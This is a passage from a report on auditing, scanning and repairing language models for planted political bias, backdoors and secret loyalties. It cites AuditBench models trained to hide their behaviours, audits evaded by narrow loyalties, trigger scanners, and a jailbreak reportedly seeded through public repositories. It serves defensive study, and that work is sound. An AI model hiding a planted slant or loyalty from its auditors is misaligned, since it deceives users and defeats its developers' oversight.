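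Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who checks 20 topics every week will get about one a week even if nothing has changed (own arithmetic). The auditor should retest any flagged topic with new questions before anyone edits a prompt or accuses someone of running a campaign.

### Auditing a model's behaviour

A developer that suspects a bias can examine the model more closely than an outsider can. Some auditors use another AI model to question the suspect model at length. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, which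 is close to the bias a campaign against export controls would try to instil.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write about 25,000 tokens and then had to name ten possible behaviours. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any of the ten was right, and repeated each audit 16 times. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The success rate on the hardest group of models, averaged over all tools, was 22.2%.

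The choice of tool made a large difference for the AI regulation model. For one version of it, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 audits using conversation alone, in 15 with the best questioning tools, and in up to 14 with tools that read the model's internal activity. Across all the models, though, the internal tools did worse than the best questioning tools, partly because the investigator often saw relevant evidence but failed to guess what it meant.

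These rates could be too high or too low for a real campaign. An outsider who posts propaganda on the web can't easily train a model to hide the resulting bias, so it might be easier to find. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberate training on a narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a bias that develops more diffusely. The investigator also knew there was something to find. The success rates don't show how often it would flag a clean model as biased, and direct questioning in *Phantom Transfer* wrongly flagged a clean model in 30% of tests.

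A secret loyalty is harder to audit than an open preference, because the model behaves normally most of the time. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that some planted loyalties escaped audits that only question the model. Monitoring the training data did identify poisoned examples in their experiments, even when these were a small part of the dataset. A developer therefore has good reason to keep its training data and search it after a suspicious result, but outside auditors usually can't search that data.

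### Scanning for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for a hidden trigger without knowing what it is. It works because many backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, picks out phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. An approximate copy of the trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

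The researchers tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20% (own arithmetic). A company that scanned thousands of downloadable models would need a much more precise figure.

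The scanner is much less suited to a viewpoint campaign. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, whereas a political slant can appear in many different sentences. The scanner looks for triggers, so it can't find a bias that has none. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

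Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a detection method on a model with a political backdoor. The model favoured redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the first model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary requests. They then gave both models 5,180 other prompts in 518 groups and ranked the groups by how much the models differed. The second model had never learned the hidden behaviour, so the largest differences should point towards it.

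A ranking with all the relevant groups at the top would score 1. The political backdoor scored about 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order, while the best scores for the team's three other backdoors were between 0.75 and 0.78. The method gave useful leads on the slant, though weaker ones than on the other behaviours. An auditor must still investigate the prompts it lists and decide whether the model is biased. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried a version of the attack designed to avoid detection, and report that it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

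This method could also miss a bias that needs no trigger. If the ordinary requests include the affected subject, the second model will learn the bias too, and the difference between the models will shrink. A slant on a rarely discussed policy might still be detectable, but the paper doesn't test that.

The two scanning methods may work better together. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models, so the Microsoft scanner might have missed it, but their method made the signs stronger.

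Other studies show that the work gets much harder when less is known in advance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns of activity inside the models, called features, separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and the features that detected it did not always control the response. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, knowing only the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

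### Records, access and audits in *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers should prepare for these failures by keeping better records and controlling who can change a model. They recommend recording the address and collection date of web text, and which model wrote any model-generated text. Every later change to the data should go in a log that nobody can alter without detection. More than one person should have to approve changes to the datasets and the release of a model. They also recommend testing the model after each stage of training by questioning it and examining its internals.

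Evidence supports some of this advice. The Grok incident of May 2025 supports the call for stricter approvals. Lamerton and Roger's results support searching the training data as well as questioning the model. For most of the other measures, Banerjee and Aarne argue from ordinary computer security and cite no trial at an AI company. They describe all their approaches as significantly underdeveloped and warn that complete records of a training run would probably need too much storage.

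One of their proposals is to check regularly that the model in use matches the approved one, by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. This would detect a secret swap, but not poison that was in the training data from the beginning, because then the approved model would be biased too.

They calculate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model trained on 100 trillion tokens by supplying 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. They conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate. But such a filter would also greatly increase how much a small group has to post. The earlier estimate of 6,300 posts to get 250 comments into the corpus would rise to 6.3 million, which would take ten people posting 200 comments a day each more than eight years instead of a few days (own arithmetic). The difficulty is building a filter that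 accurate without discarding too much good text, which nobody has shown to be possible at this scale.

Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of tampering, because repeated questions on sensitive subjects should reveal it. That is reasonable for a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on everything, but too optimistic for a bias on a single policy, which an auditor may never ask about. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model would scheme on someone's behalf, but say current models lack the abilities this would require.

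They also say that attacks on training data are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. If the account is right, one person influenced a major model through public data. However, the source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and the text affected the model's answers only for people who knew the trick.

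### Repairing the answers

The repair depends on where the bias comes from. If the bias disappears when web search is off, the cause is probably a retrieved page, and the developer can block the source. If it remains, the developer has to check the prompt and the weights. The table draws on cases and statements from earlier sections. Its cost entries are this report's judgment unless the text below gives a source.

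| Repair | Works on | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a page or domain | Retrieved text | Immediate once someone finds the source | Loses any good pages on the same site |
| Correct the system prompt | A bad instruction, or a bias from elsewhere that an instruction can suppress | The same night for GPT-4o | May change other answers |
| Restore an earlier model | A bias that arrived with an update | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Loses the update's improvements |
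| Tune the model again | Bad tuning data, and some effects of pretraining | No published time for a political bias | New tests on many subjects |
| Repeat pretraining without the text | A bias in the pretrained model | Months | The whole training run |

A developer can block a source on fairly weak evidence, because blocking is quick and easy to undo. Retuning the model should require much stronger evidence, because it changes answers for everyone and could introduce a new slant. After any repair, the developer should repeat the original questions and ask others on related subjects.

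The earlier experiments with clean tuning data show that a developer can often reduce the effect of harmful training text for much less than the cost of a full retrain. DFRLab writes that once such text is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", which may be true for removing every trace. Banerjee and Aarne caution that tuning can suppress an obvious bias while subtler patterns persist, and that it is difficult to trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens.

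They also say that restarting a frontier model's training would be "financially catastrophic", so a developer is very unlikely to do it over slanted answers on export controls. It would more plausibly correct the prompt, retune the model and remove the sources that caused the slant before training the next model. It would also have to check any synthetic text that the biased model had generated for training its successor, or the slant might return.

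### Legal duties

European law gives chatbot providers some reasons to act, but it doesn't set a limit on political slant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A large foreign campaign might count as a systemic risk, but a modest bias on one policy probably would not. According to volny.centrum.cz, nobody is directly liable when an AI system spreads disinformation, although providers must be transparent and mitigate the risk.

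EU sanctions are more specific, prohibiting companies from broadcasting content from listed outlets such as RT or helping others do so. It is less clear whether this covers a chatbot that summarises an RT article and links to it. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* says that chatbots do not formally breach the sanctions, but it cites web traffic data showing that they sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian and pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025. ChatGPT alone sent more than 88,000 visits to RT, a tiny part of RT's total traffic.

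A provider could easily block the listed outlets' own domains, but their articles would still reach the provider through other sites. In April 2026, DFRLab reported on its *Security & Defense* page that the Pravda network was still republishing sanctioned Russian media and exploiting gaps in EU enforcement.
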